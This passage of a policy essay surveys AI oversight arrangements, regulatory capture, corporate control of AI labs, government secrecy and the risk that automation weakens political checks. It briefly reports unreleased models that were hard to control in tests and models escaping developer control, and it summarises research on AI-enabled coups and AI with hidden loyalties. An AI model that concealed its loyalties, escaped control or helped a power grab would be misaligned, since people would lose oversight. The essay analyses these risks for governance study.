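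Each company hires its own auditor, and the Accord sends the findings to the company's board. Even if the auditor finds something alarming, the company decides whether to release the model. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the largest risks out of the audit. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation. His request fits Stigler's account of firms seeking regulation that benefits them, but the Accord does leave these points undefined.

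The administration wanted an arrangement like this. The vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. There was also a precedent under President Biden, when 16 companies had made voluntary commitments on AI by July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

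The signatories disagree about what should follow. *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord a start that the whole industry could agree to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called it only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. The Accord allows for later laws. The companies will have written the first draft of any binding rules that Congress models on the audits, and will have avoided legislation if Congress decides that the Accord makes it unnecessary.

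Outsiders have also struggled to learn what the administration plans. In September 2026 a coalition asked the administration to publish its framework for overseeing frontier AI so that Congress could use it in writing legislation. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews of AI models.

### Anthropic's draft bill

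In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

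Independent evaluators would register with the department and check each company's models. They would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk. A company could pay its evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

Setting an evaluator's fee independently of its findings removes only the most direct incentive to be lenient. The company being assessed can still choose whom to hire next year, and it may prefer an evaluator known for finding few problems to one that charges the same fee but is known for finding serious ones. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the financial crisis of 2008, because the banks that sold securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere.

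Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock predicting that auditors under Anthropic's draft bill would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A licensing system could limit this by excluding careless evaluators, but the draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would prevent the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for them or for what counts as a safe model.

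Hashim's other main criticism concerns the court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The bill would also override several state laws on frontier AI.

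Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) repeats a statement in which Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it had promoted since June. Within days, the company conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The public had little reason to read the bill, so Olson's theory makes such a response look unlikely. But a few specialists at advocacy groups read it for everyone else, which they could do only because somebody had leaked the text.

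### Three proposals in Congress

Hashim compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. That version had licensing requirements for evaluators but, like Anthropic's draft, would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, counts the revised bill among three major proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Congress has passed none of them.

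The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Under Anthropic's draft, the company could go ahead unless the government won in court. A slow or understaffed agency would therefore delay the company under the MONITOR Act but favour it under Anthropic's draft.

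The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and these evaluators would not need the companies to hire them again. The draft would also make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to third parties, which could give companies a reason to look for problems themselves. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the length would double five times before most of the measures took effect.

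If one agency can approve or refuse every frontier model, companies could have more reason to influence its staff than they have under the Accord, where they have little to gain. Schiff's proposal would therefore need more protection against capture than a weak law would.

### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

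These assessors can see things that a regulator relying on company reports would miss. METR has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it has no fees to lose by displeasing them. But it needs the companies' permission for access, and it cannot stop a release.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, but even they can grow too close to the people they supervise. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much. He found that they often deferred to the banks, and one employee told him of seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

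| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who chooses the evaluator | Who receives or publishes findings | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The companies, within a text agreed with the White House | The company, which also pays | The company's board committee | The company |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress, with no later standards from the Commerce Department | The company, which may also pay | The Commerce Department, if the risk is imminent | A federal court |
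| Three proposals in Congress | Congress and a new regulator | Varies; the government under the SAFE AI Act | The regulator | The government |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | Anthropic | METR, after narrow redactions | Anthropic |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement with each assessor | OpenAI | The assessors, after redactions and possible delays | OpenAI |

### How to tell capture from agreement

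A regulator and a company may agree because the company is right. Both might want every new model tested for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and it would be foolish for a regulator to reject the idea just because Anthropic had suggested it. The agencies in the Yackees' study likewise may have followed businesses' comments because those comments contained better evidence. Even Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft has better rules than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

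A regulator that is hostile to AI companies may still be serving private interests rather than the public. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, among others. Any of them might try to turn a regulator against a competing product that the public wants.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which they edited, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss require more proof of capture than a result that an industry likes. An accuser should state what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute, and then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this shift and that its actions explain a good part of it.

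Applying the test to Anthropic's bill requires a view of the public interest. A reasonable view is that the government should be able to stop a model likely to kill many people, but not use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic has reason to stress the risk of punishment, because the Pentagon has designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. A court hearing protects against that kind of abuse. It is less clear why the court should have to consider the downsides of blocking a model but not those of releasing it.

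The accusation fails at the next step, at least so far, because policy hasn't changed. Anthropic's draft is weaker than July's FRONTIER Act, but neither is law. The three proposals now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, so the debate has, if anything, moved away from what Anthropic asked for.

Anthropic wrote the bill and took it to legislators, but its motive is less clear. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the company worries more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. A company with that motive could weaken public protection without intending to, which would make capture hard to prove even if the bill passed.

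Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, in which a regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without it. Anthropic's bill would add evaluations and security rules that federal law lacks. But Calvin argues that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. If he is right, and such orders matter more than the evaluations, the country would be safer with no new law.

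## Why do secrecy and speed move decisions about AI to fewer people?

Whatever laws Congress passes, people inside companies and government agencies will make many of the most important decisions about AI. Even when an organisation's board or its thousands of members have formal power over these decisions, a handful of people can make them in practice. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that this happens in every large organisation.

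Michels's main case was the German Social Democratic Party, to which he had belonged. It was committed to equality, so he thought that if even this party had an oligarchy, others would too. Hundreds of thousands of members can't debate every question, so they elect leaders and hire officials. The officials work on party business all day. They learn the rules, edit the newspapers, manage the money and decide what the next meeting will discuss. A member with a job elsewhere hears about a question late, and mostly from the people whose decision he might want to challenge. Michels called this tendency toward rule by a few the "iron law of oligarchy". He also thought conflict strengthened it, because a party that wants to win has to act quickly, and consulting everyone is slow.

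The best-known counterexample is the American printers' union. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes how two parties had competed inside it for decades, with members often voting the governing party out of office. Printers knew one another well, local branches were independent, and a defeated leader could go back to a well-paid trade. The German Greens had less success in the 1980s with a rule that made members of parliament hand over their seats halfway through a term, and they soon dropped it.

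Michels found a strong tendency, but "iron law" overstates it. The printers escaped it because they had a permanent opposition that knew the union's business and could lose without serious harm. Secrecy makes such an opposition much harder to maintain.

### How deadlines and secrets shrink the circle

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model in 30 days. Six groups want to review it one after another, and each needs five days, so all six can finish. If a rival then announces a release in ten days and the company decides to match it, only two groups can finish, and the chief executive probably chooses which two. Similarly, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's new models, while testers of GPT-4 had months.

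When time is short, decisions tend to fall to the people who already have the information. This does not always centralise decisions, since armies often let junior officers decide during a fast battle because they can see the ground and headquarters can't. For an unreleased AI model, however, the people with the information are a small group at the company.

Secrecy determines how small the group is. Suppose each person who learns of a secret plan has a 1% chance of leaking it and a 5% chance of noticing a serious mistake in it, independently of everyone else. With n people,

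P(no leak) = 0.99ⁿ

P(someone notices the mistake) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

A group of ten has a 90% chance of keeping the secret but only a 40% chance of noticing the mistake. With 100 people, the chance of noticing the mistake rises to over 99%, but the chance of keeping the secret falls to 37%. A leader who mainly fears leaks will therefore choose a small group. That group's real chance of noticing the mistake may be even lower than 40%, because leaders tend to trust people who think as they do.

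Classification, the legal form of secrecy, also weakens the objections that remain. Officials who disagree can't explain why in public, and critics without security clearances have no good answer to the claim that the secret evidence would change their minds.

Emergencies have a similar effect, since many laws let a president or minister act before consulting others. Declared emergencies can also last a long time. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades, although it would lapse if they did nothing.

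### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 to keep decisions about advanced AI away from people who would profit from them. When OpenAI created a company in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. Investors' returns were capped, at first at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

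In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The board had legal power over the company but could not run it without staff.

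OpenAI's board depended on managers for information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The employees' revolt after the board fired Sam Altman fits poorly with Michels's claim that a few leaders come to control any organization, because hundreds of people overruled four directors. But they did so to restore Altman, and many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of employees' shares.

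In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The reorganisation removed the ceiling on returns, but the Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

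The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, set conditions before allowing the change. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. A committee of the Foundation can also stop the release of a model, though no case of it doing so is publicly known.

These powers are strong on paper, but largely the same people sat on both boards. The agreement with Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation's directors thought the company was rushing a release, most of them would be objecting to their own decision as company directors. The agreement may also change. If the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys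 general to modify the agreement.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It says this form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answer to the public. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for people with no financial stake in the company. The trustees choose their own successors.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, shows that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, however many shares Anthropic sells. The public bought $81.3 billion of stock, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but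 ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders.

The founders face some limits. If most of them can't agree, their votes follow those of the public shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the special share also disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days.

In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, which gave trust-appointed directors a majority on the board, Anthropic announced. By October one of the trust's four seats was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the blogger loops (2026). The vacancy therefore suspended the trust's majority. The trust is not publicly known to have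 removed a director.

Others may be able to overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls this "a kind of failsafe". Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that under the new structure the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

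Founder control has the reasonable purpose of preventing investors who want quick returns from forcing Anthropic to release a model that its founders consider dangerous. But it also prevents investors from stopping the founders if they decide to release one. The trust could replace directors who allowed such a release, but it has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Choosing directors is also slow, and a race with competitors may force a decision within days.

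### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also override a company's decisions. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, then asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors in their Pentagon work.

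The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's founders, so a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. A supplier that can change its model could also fail the military during a war. Anthropic has argued that current models are too unreliable to select targets without a human, and that AI allows surveillance on a scale that existing law was not written for.

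The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the courts have split. In August 2026, a federal court in California found one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its own models as a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

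That reasoning could apply to almost any AI company that updates its models. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) also describes the company's complaint that the secretary skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. These steps take time, but they let a company show that the department has its facts wrong.

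Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Courts can therefore still check the Pentagon, but slowly. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot". Unless Congress writes a rule, a few executives or a few officials will decide how the military may use AI, whoever wins the case.

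### The NSA and the cryptography findings

Anthropic at least knew which decision to challenge, but the public had no such chance in the summer of 2026, when AI companies privately told the US government about new mathematical results that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google disclosed them to the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, and to the government's AI testing centre. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

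According to VandeHei, the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared China could steal it. The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted to limit further research to a small team working with the agency. The NSA has since disputed the reports of a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. They did not announce a pause. They argued that they need to know what a model can do before releasing it, that early discovery gives defenders time, and that adversaries could make the same discoveries. They restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods.

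Both sides have a good case for keeping the methods secret. A published attack would help criminals immediately, while banks and governments may need years to replace their encryption. Even the two companies expect to need until the first half of 2027 to replace theirs. The two sides disagree about whether more research helps defenders more than it helps someone who steals the results, and outsiders can't judge that without knowing how well the companies protect them.

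The public could not tell how serious the problem was. On 2 December the NSA warned of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a joint statement, it and two other agencies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

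VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he considers the government's handling of the encryption problem smart. The NSA may well be the only agency with the skills to do this, but the government could publish the rules of review and still keep an attack secret. In 2017 the White House published its procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws that agencies find, without revealing the flaws. A similar document for AI models could explain who may block a model, on what grounds, and how a company can appeal.

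### Models that only their owners can use

The cryptography findings came from models that the public can't use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, found that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to the sources, these models have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely.

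Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

A company that withholds a dangerous model stops outsiders from misusing it, but if the company keeps using the model itself, it gains an ability that nobody else has. It could use the model to write better code, plan its business or train a successor. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that executives or officials could demand exclusive access to the best systems on security grounds. In its most extreme scenario, one person uses such access to design weapons, hack military systems or find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. That scenario assumes AI that surpasses top human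 experts in these fields and someone willing to attempt a coup, but gaining a commercial or political advantage requires much less.

The size of the advantage depends on how long the company waits to release a model. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks AI can complete grows fourfold in about seven months. If every leading company held its models back for that long, their staff could give AI tasks four times as long as outsiders could. Open-weight models probably also lag further behind the best internal models than Raschka's figures show, because Raschka compared them with the best *public* closed models.

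Partial release lets a developer choose who gets access. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. This protected many people who use that software. But Anthropic decided whose systems mattered most, and a hospital or small country outside the programme had to wait for access.

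Forethought recommends sharing capabilities with several independent groups and making security strong enough to stop even senior executives from misusing a model. Embedded assessors could help prevent such misuse, since they can see how a company uses its own systems. A company could also let only its testers use a dangerous model. It would then lose the model's commercial advantage, so a company in a race is unlikely to do this unless its rivals do the same.

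### Was atomic secrecy temporary?

Companies and officials may reply that secrecy is needed only until defences catch up. The history of American atomic secrets supports part of this claim. During the Second World War, very few members of Congress knew about the project to build the atomic bomb. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military spending, dropped an inquiry into one of its plants at the war secretary's request. He received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945.

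The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept most nuclear information secret in peacetime. It also created a civilian commission to run the nuclear programme and a congressional committee that the commission had to keep informed. Congress has not passed an equivalent law for the reviews of AI models that VandeHei describes.

The Soviet Union, helped by spies, soon learned the central secret and tested a bomb in August 1949. The loss of the American monopoly made the race more urgent, though it could also have been a reason to widen the debate. The commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, but the public heard little of the argument before Truman approved work on the weapon in January 1950. His final meeting on the decision, with three senior officials, lasted about seven minutes.

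The US government opened up much of civilian nuclear technology in the mid-1950s, when it wanted companies to build power stations, but other secrets lasted far longer. In 1947, an official of the Atomic Energy Commission ordered that documents about radiation experiments on people stay secret because they could have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The government released that order in the 1990s.

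Atomic secrecy was temporary where rivals could discover the science or companies could profit from it, and lasted longest where it protected officials from embarrassment. AI companies want to sell their technology, so they will probably release many abilities fairly soon, but they have less reason to reveal a failed safety test or what they used a model for before its release. Making secrecy expire automatically would help, but the Iran emergency suggests that renewal becomes routine when the people who hold the extra power can extend it themselves.

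## What happens to political checks when AI replaces human labour?

Even a small group of decision-makers has always needed many others to carry out its decisions. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators climbed the fences to get in and voted 190–0 to end it. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag them out, but that he had not obeyed. Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025 and partly credited the end of martial law to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

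Often people do obey. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the army removed him and went in without him. A refusal works when many others refuse too, or when the person refusing is hard to replace. AI could make almost everyone easy to replace. The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers and owners have needed soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers.
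2. These people can refuse, leave or bargain.
3. AI could do their work.
4. Their leverage could therefore fall even if every law stays the same.

History supports the first step well. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the cooperation of the army, the police and the civil service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that states paid for mass schooling and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. The second step applies to some people more than others, since a strike by power-station engineers disrupts a country much sooner than a strike by historians.

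The third step is a forecast. AI already does a good deal of office work, but soldiers and police also do physical work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect capable robots to arrive later than AI that can match office workers. A government could therefore probably automate its tax office well before its riot police.

A simple example illustrates the fourth step. A government raises $120 billion a year in tax, including $96 billion from workers. The workers threaten a month-long general strike unless it adopts a reform that would cost $5 billion. The strike would cost the government $8 billion in revenue, so giving in is cheaper. Some years later, AI companies pay most of the tax, and workers pay only $12 billion of the same $120 billion. The same strike would now cost the government $1 billion, so refusing the reform is cheaper, even though workers still have the same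 right to strike. The example ignores workers' ability to vote the government out, and much of the disagreement about the argument concerns how far that vote would protect them.

### A coup or a slow decline

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the argument to seizures of power by a small group. A general or president who plans a coup has to persuade, pay or frighten many people, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plot. If AI systems that obey the plotter operate the weapons and run the ministries, the plotter needs far fewer accomplices. *AI-Enabled Coups* also warns of AI systems with hidden loyalties, which would appear to serve an institution but actually serve someone else.

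This version requires someone to plot it, but the early steps can be legal. A president could replace officials with obedient AI systems to save money, and think of using them against the constitution only after losing an election.

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of their institutions without any plot. They argue that institutions give people roughly what they want partly through explicit control, since people vote and choose what to buy, and partly through implicit control, since institutions can't function without human work and thought. Competition could remove the implicit control by pushing institutions to automate, even if everyone involved acts sensibly and within the law. A country that keeps human officials and soldiers might fall behind one that automates, just as a company that keeps human staff might lose to a cheaper rival.

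Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems what to legislate, how to word it and even what the existing law is, and voters can no longer follow the decisions well enough to object. In the worse one, governments come to treat human involvement as a source of error or danger, and people struggle to keep basic freedoms.

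Kulveit and colleagues also see a problem with the popular proposal to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income if AI replaces human workers. This would protect living standards, but citizens would depend on the government for money when it no longer depended on them for revenue. They would therefore have less bargaining power, even though they would need to control the government more than ever.

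The weakest part of their case is the claim that the implicit pressure may matter more than elections. They illustrate the claim with historical examples but do not measure the pressure, and they admit that its importance is hard to see because no society has ever been without it.

### Owners who don't need workers

Drago and Laine start with how AI could replace a company's staff from the bottom up, which they call "pyramid replacement". In their scenario, an AI system in 2030 does any junior employee's tasks 20% faster and 10% better, for $10,000 a year. Most companies would cut staff gradually. They would stop hiring graduates, then use the next recession as an occasion for layoffs, and repeat this at higher levels as the technology improved. At a few companies, the board might eventually replace the chief executive.

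Drago and Laine argue that states and companies that get their income from AI lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, which they call the *intelligence curse*. Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same loss, but the remedies differ. Drago and Laine want to keep people economically necessary by building AI that makes individuals more productive and answers to them. Kulveit and colleagues also consider requiring human oversight and taxing income from AI, but they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps because companies and countries could gain so much by avoiding them.

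Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries transferred wealth and power to democratic states partly because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. Even a feudal lord needed peasants, a clerk and a blacksmith. Carvalho reasons that an owner with enough AI and robots would need no such workers, and so would have no material reason to pay for public schools or a universal basic income.

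Such an owner might even leave the market. In Carvalho's example, a family owns a car factory, sells the cars and uses the profit to pay for food and servants. The state taxes the profit, the wages and the purchases. Then the family converts the factory to make robots, which grow its food and clean its house. The family no longer sells cars, pays servants or buys food, so none of those taxes apply.

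AI could also make protest harder. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and that the purchases reduced it. This is some of the strongest evidence for any of the four versions, though it shows governments using AI to help police rather than replace them.

Another of Carvalho's mechanisms depends on a few companies controlling the best models. They could merge with the security services into what he calls an "AI complex", raise prices once customers had reorganised around AI, and cut off firms or even countries that displeased them. Carvalho accepts that cheap, widely available models would weaken this mechanism. But such models would not make elites depend on workers again. A clerk whose job AI can do has no more leverage when a hundred companies sell that AI than when one does.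 So even if Goldstein and Salib are right that AI is not a natural monopoly, most people could still lose power. Carvalho presents all this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but terrible outcome.

### Is AI revenue like oil revenue?

Drago and Laine, like Kulveit and colleagues, compare a future AI economy to a *rentier state*, which is funded mainly by outside income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on its citizens. If the comparison is good, oil should already have weakened democracy in oil-rich countries. Political scientists disagree about whether it has.

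The best-known evidence that oil wealth weakens democracy comes from Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, allowing for other differences such as income. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, both inside and outside the Middle East. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but agricultural exports did not. Ross tested three explanations and found at least some evidence for each: governments with oil buy support with low taxes and favours, they spend more on repression, and oil wealth does not bring the social changes that usually help democracy.

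Comparisons between countries can mislead, however. A country with bad courts and corrupt officials may attract little industry apart from oil, and the same institutions may keep it authoritarian. Oil and dictatorship would then go together even if neither caused the other. To avoid this problem, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed each country over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and many of their tests suggested that resources had helped democracy.

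Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect had changed during those two centuries. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil until governments nationalised the industry, mostly in the 1970s. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered democracy after nationalisation but not before. This seems a reasonable reading of both results, although it rests on only a few decades of data.

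If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of AI revenue depends on who receives it. Private companies currently collect most of it, so a government would have to tax or take over those companies to become a rentier state. The evidence from oil states also mostly concerns autocracies that last, and gives less reason to expect an established democracy to collapse. Norway, for example, was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

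The comparison with oil states understates the danger in another way, because a ruler with oil revenue can do without taxpayers but still needs soldiers and workers. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenue in 1978. Then oil workers went on strike, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his government fell. A ruler whose army and oilfields ran on obedient AI would not have needed either group.

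### Votes, jobs and rival elites

Retired people are a good counterexample to the argument. Most no longer work, few could fight, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax. Yet governments in rich democracies are afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Legal power can evidently protect people who have little economic leverage.

But votes count only if officials report them honestly and the police and army obey the winner. If AI replaced accountants and factory workers but not officials, police or soldiers, elections could still protect everyone else much as they protect pensioners. If AI replaced the officials, police and soldiers too, and obeyed whoever was already in office, a leader who lost an election might stay in power. How governments use AI may therefore matter more for democracy than how many jobs it destroys.

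The worry that AI will make government too complicated for voters is less convincing. Few voters read legislation now, and AI could explain a bill to anyone who asked.

Demand for human work may also last longer than the four versions assume. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that current models differ widely on which occupations and sectors are vulnerable. Drago and Laine list regulation, unions and sceptical managers among the factors that could slow automation. The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) adds tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and find hard to write down.

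*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held so far. In April 2025, Drago and Laine cited research showing that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months, and METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is about half that.

A job does not guarantee leverage, though. Supermarket cashiers may keep their jobs for years because customers like them, but they can't win much by striking if the owner can install machines the next morning. Workers' leverage falls when they become cheap to replace, which may be long before anyone replaces them. Conversely, if AI could do everything except maintain its own data centres, a few thousand electricians would have more bargaining power than any union today.

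Elites may also check one another. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government and an AI company can have quite different interests. Carvalho expects governments to lose income tax revenue just as more people need support, which would force them to bargain with AI companies over new taxes. The companies would gain influence, but neither side could easily rule alone.

Rivalry within an elite can help outsiders. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that part of Britain's elite supported a wider franchise in the nineteenth century because it wanted governments to spend on public goods, such as clean water, instead of favours for a few. On that account, fear of revolt was not the only reason the vote was extended. But elites can also settle matters among themselves. In 1215 English barons forced King John to accept limits on his power in Magna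 Carta, but many of its protections applied only to free men, and much of the population was not free.

### AI that obeys the law before its operator

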